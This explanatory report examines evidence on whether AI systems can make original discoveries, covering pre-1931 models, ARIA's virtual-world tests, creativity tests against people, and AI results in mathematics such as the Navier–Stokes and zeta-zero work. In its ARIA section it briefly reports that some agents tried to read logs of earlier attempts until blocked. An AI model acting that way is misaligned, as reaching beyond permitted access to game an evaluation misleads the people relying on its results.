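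Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, was the largest model of this kind that its makers knew of when they released it. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) plan to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter patented in 1935. So far they have tested whether models that have never read about digital computers can write programs in Python, a modern programming language. Each model saw a few example programs and had 100 attempts at each problem. The correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In one case, the model saw a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. The change is tiny, but the model can't have found the answer in its training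 data.

Levine and colleagues found it hard to keep later text out of their training data, because old books acquire modern introductions and archives misdate documents. An earlier version of talkie had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has some about the Second World War and the division of Germany. According to the model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, one of Hla's models, his standard base model includes some data from after 1900.

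One can look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts later writing:

bits per byte = log₂(1/P(text)) / length of the text in bytes

How badly a model predicts a text can be measured with a figure that rises as the probability the model gives the text falls. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) divides this figure for writing from after a model's cutoff by the figure for earlier writing. The ratio is 1.41 for talkie, 1.30 for TypewriterLM and 1.19 for TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model whose training text stops at 1875. A ratio close to 1 would suggest that later writing had leaked into the training text, or just that the model predicts everything badly. But the ratio is based on averages, so it can't rule out a single leaked page that could invalidate a test of invention. An encyclopaedia article on relativity might have 1,000 tokens, or one part in 260 million of talkie's training text.

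The failures so far are weak evidence for the sceptic, because these models are small by current standards and were trained on badly scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions of old books was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, or 70% after some automatic cleaning. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing, but on text from the Web. Such a twin would make a good control for the relativity test. If it can't follow the derivation of general relativity even after training on text about it, the old model's failure probably reflects its size and not a general inability to make leaps.

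### Problems without a published answer

Researchers can avoid relying on past discoveries by inventing the laws to be discovered. ARIA, a British government research funding agency, built five virtual worlds, each with about five rules unlike those on Earth. An AI agent had up to 24 hours to explore each world with three to six instruments, and then submitted a theory. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every rule in a world of causal relationships, and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics.

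This is good evidence that language models can find rules they haven't read. But ARIA counted only the best of three runs and didn't penalise wrong rules. An agent that completely solves a world in a third of its runs would get a perfect best-of-three score about 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³). In early trials, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts, so ARIA blocked access to them. Comparing the agents with people would require giving people the same worlds and instruments.

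Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and his colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张, the model learned something about the orbits but produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. A model can therefore be useful for prediction without having found the law, so a test of discovery has to examine the law itself. An agent that designs experiments may do better than a model that only predicts.

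*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, restates famous discoveries as puzzles without the usual technical terms. This makes it harder for a model to rely on recall, though it may still recognise a famous idea when it is reworded.

### Checking a claimed discovery

If a company announces that its AI system has proved an important conjecture about networks, the first question is whether the proof was already in print. The company may not know everything in its own training data, and a search under the usual keywords can miss an old paper that used different words. In October 2025, for example, a claim that a model had solved open problems proved false because the model had found existing solutions. Companies increasingly use AI to check for novelty, so these checkers need testing too. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tests them by disguising recent papers as new proposals, at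 four levels of difficulty, and including the originals among the papers the checker can consult.

The company should also report its failures. If the system tried 10,000 conjectures and proved 20, its success rate is 0.2%, which may still be very useful but is a different achievement from proving 20 out of 25. Failures also affect how far to trust the successes. If the company's reviewers accept every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones, they will accept the 20 correct proofs and about 100 wrong ones, so only one accepted proof in six is right. A person or program with no stake in the result should therefore check the accepted proofs again. Lean would remove most of these errors, provided that the formal statement is the intended conjecture.

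Naming the problem in advance prevents the company from trying thousands of obscure questions and then declaring the one it solved important. Physicists make a similar distinction between explaining a known fact and predicting a new one. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives the example of general relativity. The theory explained a drift of 43 arcseconds per century in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for decades. Its prediction about starlight was a different kind of evidence, because observers confirmed it only afterwards, during the eclipse of 1919.

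This control doesn't suit a system that is supposed to find its own problems. For such a system, the company could name the field, the deadline and the judges beforehand, and let the system choose the question.

### Removing the human guide

A complete record of what people contributed would include who chose the problem, what people told the system, which attempts they stopped, and who noticed a promising one. Anthropic (2026) summarises a physics case in which people identified the problem and a model found a simple formula hidden in complicated expressions. An essay quoted by NewsNowGR compares this sort of work to finding a needle after someone else has built the haystack and pointed to the right part of it.

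The length of an expert's hint is a poor measure of how much it helps. If only one of 1,000 plausible approaches to a problem works, an expert who suggests it in seven words, such as "try treating it as a random walk", may have raised the chance of success a thousandfold.

A better test is to repeat the work with the guide removed or replaced. The same model could attempt 100 fresh problems with an expert, with a student, and with a script that only writes "check your work and continue", and the expert could also attempt them alone. If the expert and the model together solved 60, the model with the script 45, and the expert alone 5, then replacing the expert with the script would lose 15 solutions, and removing the model would lose 55. If the student did as well as the expert, the model's success would depend on a person's attention but not on an expert's knowledge.

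One can turn these numbers into shares by averaging what each partner adds when they come first and when they come second, a method that economists call the Shapley value:

expert's share = (5 + (60 − 45)) / 2 = 10

model's share = (45 + (60 − 5)) / 2 = 50

The shares add up to the 60 problems solved. But if neither partner solved any alone, the method would give them 30 each, and that equal split would be only a convention, because both were indispensable.

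The person guiding the model shouldn't know the answers. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because he was reacting to small movements that people made when he reached the right number. A mathematician who knows how a proof ends may likewise encourage the right draft without meaning to. The experiment also needs problems that are still unsolved, or a model trained before they were solved, since a model trained later may have seen the published proof.

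### What would support the sceptic

A failure shows less than people often suppose. If a system fails *n* independent attempts at similar problems, the largest success rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A system that has failed 300 times in a row might still succeed about once in 100 tries, which could be enough if it has a checker to identify the successes. More failures would lower this figure for that system, but they can't prove that a better one is impossible.

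*InquiTree* (2026) provides some evidence for the sceptic. It set agents research tasks drawn from published papers, and every model it tested except DeepSeek-R1 did worse on papers that appeared after its training data ended. This suggests that part of their apparent skill was memory. But these models still scored above zero on the newer papers, and scientists probably also do better on work they have already read about.

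Failures to ask good questions would be more serious. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that science needs "a B student who sees and questions what everyone else missed", not one who can answer everything (Wolf). Researchers can test this by having a model propose questions as if at some past date, then checking whether later papers took them up or answered them. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) applied this test to astronomy. One method that used GPT-4.1 did about as well with dates after the model's training data ended as with earlier ones. This is weak evidence of foresight, because the questions were so broad that later papers took up 92% to 98% of them in every period and answered few.

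The sceptic's case would be much stronger if failures of this kind lasted while everything else improved. For example, over ten years, with thousands of times more computing, systems might learn to solve nearly every mathematical problem people set them, yet never introduce a concept that mathematicians wanted to use. Slow experiments or fickle critics couldn't explain that failure, because mathematicians can check proofs easily. The case would be stronger still if people with the same books and a comparable amount of time kept introducing such concepts. A failure to write great novels would be harder to interpret, because developers have no reliable way to judge novels when training a system.

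Success in one field is equally limited evidence about others. GPT-5.5 got a perfect result in ARIA's chemistry world but not in its physics world, although the same agent used the same method in both.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A system produced an idea new to history | Outsiders confirm the result and find no earlier version in print or in the training data | The idea turns up in an older paper |
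| The system did it without expert help | It succeeds about as often when a script replaces the expert | It fails when the guide doesn't know the answer |
| Its stories or pictures equal those of professionals | Judges who don't know the authors rate both equally, after equal selection | The machine's advantage disappears when nobody selects its best work |
| Machines can open new fields | A concept from a machine supports years of other people's research | Machines solve ever more set problems but produce no such concept |
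| Present methods can't make conceptual leaps | Results stop improving despite much more computing and better data, while people succeed | One controlled success by a system built with present methods |
| No machine can equal human inventiveness | A sound argument from principle | A machine that equals it |
| Machines equal human inventiveness in general | Success in many unlike fields, including those without a checker | Uneven results, such as ARIA's |

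### Moving the bar

Enthusiasts often complain that whenever a machine passes a test of creativity or intelligence, sceptics replace the test with a harder one. If sceptics always do this, no evidence could change their minds.

Sceptics reply that the early tests were badly chosen. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but could only play chess. This showed that chess needs less general intelligence than people had thought, so it was reasonable to stop using it as the test. Riedl gives another example, a chatbot that supposedly passed the Turing Test by matching simple templates.

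A sceptic who sets a new test should still admit what the old result disproved. Anyone who said no machine would ever play brilliant chess was wrong, even if chess is a poor measure of intelligence. The people being compared with machines should also be able to pass the new test. Hassabis has said that solving a conjecture isn't enough and that AI would need to produce groundbreaking conjectures, as a new Einstein would, or art like Picasso's or Mozart's (heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*). This is a fair test of whether machines can match the greatest people, but hardly anyone alive would pass it.

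Whether people have changed their standard for AI after a new result depends on what they said beforehand. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. NewsNowGR says that this doesn't meet Hassabis's test. That is correct and consistent with his earlier standard, because in February he had asked for a new physical theory. But someone who had predicted that AI would never solve such a problem couldn't use his test to defend that prediction.

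Enthusiasts can also lower the bar. A company that promises new physics and delivers a faster way to search old papers has done something useful, but it hasn't kept its promise. Both sides could avoid most of these quarrels by writing down the task, the judges, the amount of human help allowed and the deadline before anyone runs the system.

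## How do AI systems compare with people in creativity tests, writing and art?

Psychologists mostly measure creativity by testing divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied ideas when a problem has no single answer. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), test-takers name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Rosemary and prickle would be a better start than shoes and soccer, according to *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026). In the Alternate Uses Task, test-takers suggest unusual uses for an everyday object. Using a brick as a paperweight, for example, earns more credit than using it to build a house.

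People usually have to rate the uses, but a computer can score the DAT. It represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to occur together in a huge body of text, and compares the lists. Two words that appear in similar contexts have a similarity close to 1, and two unrelated words have one close to 0. Then

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity between pairs of words)

Suppose someone writes cat, dog and algebra. If cat and dog have a similarity of 0.8 and each of the other two pairs has a similarity of 0.1, the average is about 0.33 and the score is 67. If she writes harbour instead of dog, and every pair has a similarity of 0.1, the score rises to 90. The standard version uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Most scores fall between 50 and 100.

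### Average scores and top scores

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison with people. The researchers gave the Divergent Association Task (DAT) to each language model 500 times and compared the results with the scores of 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries. Most of the analysis covers older models, such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro. GPT-4 scored higher than people on average, Gemini Pro did about as well as people, and the others did worse. At its highest temperature setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than the scores of 72% of people.

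The researchers also tested a longer list of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the more creative half of people, and the top tenth scored even higher.

This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose the better half of people by their scores on this same test but averaged all 500 of each model's answers, good and bad. If 72% of people score below 85.6, then so do 22 out of every 50 people in the better half. It would be fairer to compare the top tenth of people's answers with the top tenth of a model's. Still, the result shows that a typical answer from these models was worse than a typical answer from the better half of people.

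Zhuo and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not Anthropic's Mythos, which was not publicly available. They collected 700 answers from each of 35 models and compared them with answers from 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86. Each model family's average can be calculated from their published regression, which has a separate term for each family. The five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.4, averaged about 76.8. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 together averaged about 78.8, and Kimi 2.6, a Chinese model, averaged about 83.5. On this test, the models of 2026 still score close to the average person.

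Making models bigger doesn't seem to help much beyond a certain size. The curve that Zhuo and colleagues fitted has the form

score = *c* + 11.37*L* − 2.87*L*²

where *c* depends on the family and *L* is the logarithm, to base 10, of the model's size in billions of parameters. It peaks when *L* is 11.37 / (2 × 2.87), or about 2, which means 100 billion parameters, and then falls. The fall may not be real, because a curve of this form has to turn down somewhere, and the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are outside estimates. But it gives no support to the idea that larger models will soon leave people behind on the DAT.

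Earlier reports were more favourable to AI. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 beat 96% of people when it always chose the most likely next word. A model with that setting gives essentially the same list every time, so the 96% figure describes a single list.

### A wide range and a narrow one

HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) describes a study by the University of Hong Kong's business school that compared the DAT scores of roughly 10,000 people on four continents with those of 200,000 answers from AI models. The two groups had almost the same average, about 79, but people's scores ranged from about 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. In random samples of 1,000 words from each group, the people's contained 577 different words and the models' 181. The study's preprint, *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative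 potential of human and machine creativity*, also reports that people did better at the top end.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found even more repetition. One version of GPT-4 put "ocean" in over 90% of its lists, whereas the word people chose most often, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the models. The 200,000 answers came from far fewer models, each of which had no memory of its earlier answers. A person who took the test 500 times and forgot each attempt would probably repeat herself too. The repetition is therefore weak evidence of what one model could do if asked for 500 different lists at once. But it matters in practice, because millions of people ask the same few systems for ideas in separate conversations.

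### Uses for a brick

Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024), in *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative*, found GPT-4 more original than a group of 151 people on the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task, and a third task about the consequences of unlikely events. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations.

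The size of AI's lead over people depends on how many ideas each side may offer. GPT-4 can list dozens of uses for a brick, and Hubert and colleagues let it do so before cutting its list to the number each person had given. The first uses anyone thinks of are usually obvious, so a sample from a long list contains more unusual ideas than a short list does. Huang and colleagues report that the AI's lead was moderate when researchers told it in advance to give only as many ideas as people had.

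People also did better than ChatGPT-4 on a test that asked what ambiguous abstract figures might represent. The AI's interpretations were more varied on average, but judges found the people's more creative, and the best human answers beat the best AI answers on both measures.

*Is AI more creative than humans?* (Isaacs, 2026) reports on a McMaster University study which found that AI produced "significantly more original" ideas than people. Two of the study's researchers disagree about what such results mean. Mohit Bhandari, a surgeon, still thinks people are more creative and will remain so for three to five years, because AI extrapolates from what people already know. Goran Calic, who studies management, thinks AI is better than even the best people at tasks that require speed, memory or a large number of ideas. Both may be right, because listing 200 possible names for a biscuit is a different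 kind of task from inventing one new surgical operation.

### Poems and prose

Listing words is very different from writing a poem, so Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also had models write haikus and film synopses, and compared them with human ones from websites. The human texts scored higher on an automatic measure of how far apart the ideas in a text are. But haikus are traditionally about nature, and the human haikus strayed further from nature than most of the models' did. This may have raised the human scores without making the haikus better poems.

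Readers are better judges, provided they don't know who wrote each text. In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published a blind test that used poems by ten well-known English-language poets and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5. Readers correctly identified whether a poem was by a human or AI only about 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Other readers rated the AI's poems higher on most qualities, including beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery used the first poems the model produced, so human selection can't explain the results.

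Most of these readers were not experts in poetry. Porter and Machery suggest that they preferred the AI's poems because these were easier to understand, and that they mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence produced by a machine. In this experiment, an old model pleased ordinary readers more than famous poets did. That would make the model a better poet only if a poem's quality depends on how much readers enjoy it the first time they read it.

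In a 2025 study by Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues, writers with graduate training and several AI models imitated 50 award-winning authors in short passages. Experts and ordinary readers then compared the passages in pairs without knowing which were by AI. When the models were given only instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing, while the ordinary readers were divided. The odds ratio for the experts' judgement of quality was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference and values below 1 mean a preference for the human writing.

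The researchers then trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, and the experts switched to preferring the AI passages. The odds ratio rose to 1.87 for quality and to about 8 for faithfulness to the author's style. The extra training removed clichés and other patterns that had marked the earlier passages as AI writing.

So at least some of what experts disliked in AI prose came from how companies had trained the models, and cheap further training could remove it. The task, however, was still to imitate other writers' styles in short passages. In an earlier, broader test of whole stories, cited by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, stories by language models met the criteria only a third to a tenth as often as professionals' stories did. That test used models from before 2025 that had not been trained to imitate particular authors.

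### What a label does

People tend to rate work lower when they know or believe that AI made it. Porter and Machery told some readers that a poem was by AI and others that it was by a person. Readers who thought it was by AI rated it lower, whoever had written it.

In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings that were all made by AI, but randomly labelled each one as the work of a person or of AI. The paintings were the same under either label, so any difference in ratings must have come from the label. People liked the paintings more, and found them more beautiful, profound and valuable, when they thought a person had made them.

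The label also matters when people buy art. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* cites evidence that people have very little intention of buying AI-made content and usually value art they believe is AI-made less than human art.

Blind ratings are the better evidence of how good a picture is to look at, while ratings given after people learn whether a person or an AI made it show how much they value it knowing that. The lower ratings after disclosure needn't be a mistake, since some people want art to come from another person.

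Prizes are weaker evidence than either kind of rating. *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney, won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The man who entered it said he had tried more than 600 prompts and then edited the picture, so the judges assessed his choices as well as Midjourney's output.

### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on writing with AI, published in 2024, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser let some writers of very short stories see ideas from a language model. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), readers found these writers' stories more creative and better written than those of people who worked alone, but the stories also resembled one another more.

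Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, a preprint, found that this depends on when the AI comes in. They asked native and non-native speakers of English to invent metaphors. One group worked alone, and another saw metaphors suggested by AI. A third group thought of their own metaphors and let the AI help only with explaining them. The researchers then measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic:

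| Average similarity | Alone | With the AI's ideas | With the AI's help in explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

A lower number means more variety. When the writers worked alone, the non-native speakers' metaphors varied more, but most of this difference disappeared when the AI supplied the ideas. Judges who didn't know about the AI gave higher ratings to metaphors from writers who had seen its ideas. Each writer therefore has a good reason to accept the AI's suggestions, even though the group's metaphors become less varied.

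Dong and Yakura also tried replacing the participants with models, which they told to answer as if they had each person's age, education, first language and other characteristics. The most varied set of metaphors, from Claude Sonnet 4.6, was about 75% as diverse as those by people working alone. Raising the temperature helped only up to a point. At its highest setting, one older model exceeded that level of diversity, but about one in seven of its words was gibberish.

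Using models from several companies may add less variety than it once did, because their answers have become more alike. Patel and colleagues gave the Alternate Uses Task to 68 models from 12 companies, released between March 2023 and July 2026, and measured the distance between answers from different companies' models. It fell from about 0.50 for the earliest models to below 0.40 for the latest. On a set of everyday open-ended requests, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

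Patel and colleagues suggest that models are becoming less creative, but their measurements don't establish that. They compared each model's list of uses as a single text, so some of the growing similarity may come from a shared format and length. Similar answers can also all be good, as when ten engineers independently arrive at the best design for a bridge. But there is no best use for a brick, and someone who consults three models for different views may now get less variety than she hoped for.

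### How a higher average can mean fewer brilliant ideas

A model can score higher than people on average and still produce fewer of the top-scoring answers. Suppose people's scores on a test follow a bell curve with an average of 79 and a standard deviation of 8, and a model's follow one with an average of 81 and a standard deviation of 3. A score of 90 is 1.4 standard deviations above the people's average and 3 above the model's. Out of 1,000 answers from each, about 85 of the people's and only one of the model's would score above 90.

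When many people use the same AI model, they can produce fewer different ideas as a group. If 100 people each choose at random from 1,000 possible ideas, they will come up with about 95 different ones. If they all ask a model that chooses from only 20 ideas, they will get at most 20, even if each of those is better than the average idea they would have had alone.

This matters a lot to publishers and research funders, who need a few outstanding ideas and can ignore the rest, but less to someone writing a birthday poem at short notice.

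A model can also make up for its narrow range by producing more answers. In the example, 100,000 answers would include about 135 above 90. This helps only if the good answers differ from one another and there is a way to find them. A narrow range is therefore much less of a handicap in AlphaEvolve's search for programs, which has a reliable checker, than in writing poems.

### Do the tests measure creativity in machines?

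Even in people, divergent thinking predicts creative achievement only weakly. In 2008 the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of about 0.22 between test scores and creative achievement, so differences in scores accounted for about 5% (0.22 squared) of the differences in achievement. Creative work also involves choosing among ideas and improving them, which these tests mostly leave out. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025), Haase, Hanel and Pokutta call divergent thinking "far from synonymous with creativity".

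The link between doing well on a word test and doing creative work may be even weaker for models than for people. A person who can think of ten unrelated words may have a well-stocked memory that she searches widely, which also helps her write or invent. A model might produce the words in some other way that helps with nothing else.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) found direct evidence of this problem by scoring nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database as if they were answers to the DAT. No family of models did better than the random nouns, at any temperature. A person who picked words at random from a dictionary would presumably also score very well. The test works for people because they have to think of the words themselves.

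Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues checked whether models were just listing words at random. Every model scored higher when asked for words as different as possible than when asked for any ten words. So the models follow the instruction, but this doesn't show that following it takes creativity. Descriptions of the test may also have been in the models' training data. When Nakajima and colleagues told models to maximise their DAT score, without explaining what the DAT was, most families of models scored higher than with the normal instructions.

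DAT scores would mean more if models that do well on the test also wrote better stories. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues report such a link, but their main measure of the stories was, like the DAT, based on distances between words, so the two scores partly measure the same thing. A stronger check would be whether DAT scores predict which models' stories expert readers prefer when they don't know which model wrote each one.

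Nakajima and colleagues also propose a better test, in which the model must name ten words that differ from one another but all relate to a cue word. For "unity", one Gemini model's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". Random nouns fail because they are unrelated to the cue, so the test includes the requirement of value that the DAT leaves out. Smaller families of models often scored as the most creative, while more advanced ones chose safer words. If that ranking carried over to real work, a weaker model would be a good choice for a laboratory that wants an inventive assistant.

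## What has AI contributed to mathematics that people had not found?

Famous unsolved problems in mathematics give clearer evidence of originality than lists of unrelated words do. Specialists know roughly what people have tried, and Lean can check a proof whether a person or a machine wrote it. But a machine's solution can turn out to be old. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, which was useful to him but wasn't new mathematics.

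The Fields medallist Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that the site has since collected dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has offered to check a substantial number of them, and some of the people who submitted those proofs say they aren't qualified to check them.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a better-known problem, Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, most points have four neighbours one unit away, which makes almost 2*n* pairs. Erdős found arrangements that do slightly better, and conjectured in 1946 that none does much better. Understanding AI describes this as the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved.

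Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much people helped. He prefers the evidence from First Proof, an independent project that collects research problems whose solutions their contributors know but have never posted online. In its second batch, experts refereed answers to ten such problems from four AI systems, which used models that were public by 28 May. For seven of the problems, at least one system's solution needed no more than minor revisions, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. Because the models had to find solutions that mathematicians already had, this is good evidence that machines could do much of what working mathematicians do, but not that they could do more.

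### A counterexample

In July, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture was false and that Anthropic's best model had found a counterexample that day, according to *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* profile in *Hindustan Times*.

The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps given by polynomials. For example, the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*) has an inverse that is also given by polynomials, since subtracting the square of the second coordinate from the first recovers *x*. The map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much it stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, the map has a polynomial inverse.

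Refuting the Jacobian conjecture requires a single polynomial map that has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant and sends two different points to the same place. People had failed to find such a map for 87 years, but anyone with algebra software can check one. A counterexample can be a great discovery even if it introduces no new concept.

### Zeros of the zeta function

Anthropic's other results of the year mostly concern the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how regularly the prime numbers occur. A standard estimate for the number of primes up to *x*, written li(*x*), comes from adding up 1/ln *t* for *t* up to *x*. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the estimate is too high by only 38,263. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

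error < √*x* ln *x* / 25

so the estimate for a trillion could never have been wrong by more than about 1.1 million.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked this error to the function

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which he extended to complex numbers *s* for which the sum itself makes no sense. Apart from some zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are easy to find, a zero whose real part is β contributes an error that grows roughly like *x* to the power β. Riemann's hypothesis is that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly ½, which puts them on one vertical line, the critical line. Computers have confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

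Mathematicians had therefore tried to prove that at least a fixed share of the zeros lies on the line. In 1989 they proved it for more than two fifths, and three decades later the record was only slightly above 5/12, or 41.7%. In August 2026, Alpöge and R. Furman, using Claude, raised it to slightly more than two thirds.

People might have been able to find their proof long ago. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) proves the same bound from two older papers, one by Enrico Bombieri and the other by Murty and Zaharescu, and asks whether someone could have combined them "26 years before Claude". Ye's proof suggests that someone could have, but Ye already knew that the bound was true, which makes it much easier to see which papers to combine. There are 499,500 ways to choose two papers from 1,000 that are relevant to a problem. A language model that has read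 them all can try far more pairs than a specialist can, so one would expect machines to have an advantage in this kind of originality.

### Navier–Stokes and the quarrel over credit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. If the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume, they are

∂**u**/∂t + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∇²**u** + **f**

∇·**u** = 0

where **u** is the velocity at each point, *p* is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and **f** is any outside force, such as stirring. The second term makes the motion feed back on itself, so small swirls can grow stronger, while viscosity damps them. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. The alternative is a blow-up, in which the speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

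On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents running an internal model had proved that a fluid starting at rest can blow up, and had written a Lean version of the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that the proof uses an outside force, which the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for the Navier–Stokes problem allow. On 11 September, the institute said the problem had "apparently been settled". OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the prize.

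People at OpenAI chose the problem, and the company paid for the computing. The account of what the agents then did comes from OpenAI itself. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on the same problem with Alpöge for a year. On 31 August Alpöge posted "Augustus Mirabilis", and people at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved one of Clay's prize problems. According to the *Journal*'s profile, OpenAI began its attempt the next day. It announced its proof hours after Buckmaster and Alpöge released results on related equations.

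Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the two men kept in Codex, its programming tool. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the work before it was public, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence through training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Buckmaster also accused the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck of urging him to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called this "false and inflammatory".

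Outsiders can't tell which of these accounts is true without the companies' records. But even if OpenAI saw no drafts, the rumour was useful, because believing that a rival has just solved a problem is a good reason to spend millions of dollars on it, which a researcher in 2020 didn't have.

Lean may also be changing when mathematicians publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that Buckmaster held back one result because Lean hadn't verified it yet.

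On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blow-up with no outside force, which would be a stronger result than OpenAI's. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they promised to release later, and nobody else can fully check the proof until they do.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* puts it at 377. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Alpöge, who works for a rival company, called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history".

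One of the results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which states that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. The manuscript was 49 pages long, but within weeks Maksym Radziwiłł, a number theorist at New York University, said he had reduced the argument to half a page. The AI had apparently found a short proof that people had overlooked, but its write-up was poor.

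### What Alpöge says he and Claude each did

In his other announcement of 20 November, a four-page note on his website, Alpöge wrote that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version, which covers a larger family of functions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the note at length. Its timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement of a Stepanov determinant on 6 October and ends on 16 November. So the work seems to have started from an idea that another company's AI had helped to find.

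The idea goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who in 1969 found a new proof of a simpler relative of the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose *p* is a prime, and we want to count the values of *x* from 0 to *p* − 1 for which a certain polynomial leaves the same remainder as a square when divided by *p*. The count should be about *p*/2, and the hypothesis in this setting is that it differs from *p*/2 by at most a constant times √*p*.

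Stepanov's method constructs a second polynomial, not zero everywhere, that has each of these values of *x* as a root *M* times over. For example, (*x* − 5)³ has 5 as a root three times over. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* roots, counting repetitions, so there can be at most *D*/*M* values of *x*. With the best polynomial that the method can construct, this gives

number of values ≤ *p*/2 + *aM* + *bp*/*M*

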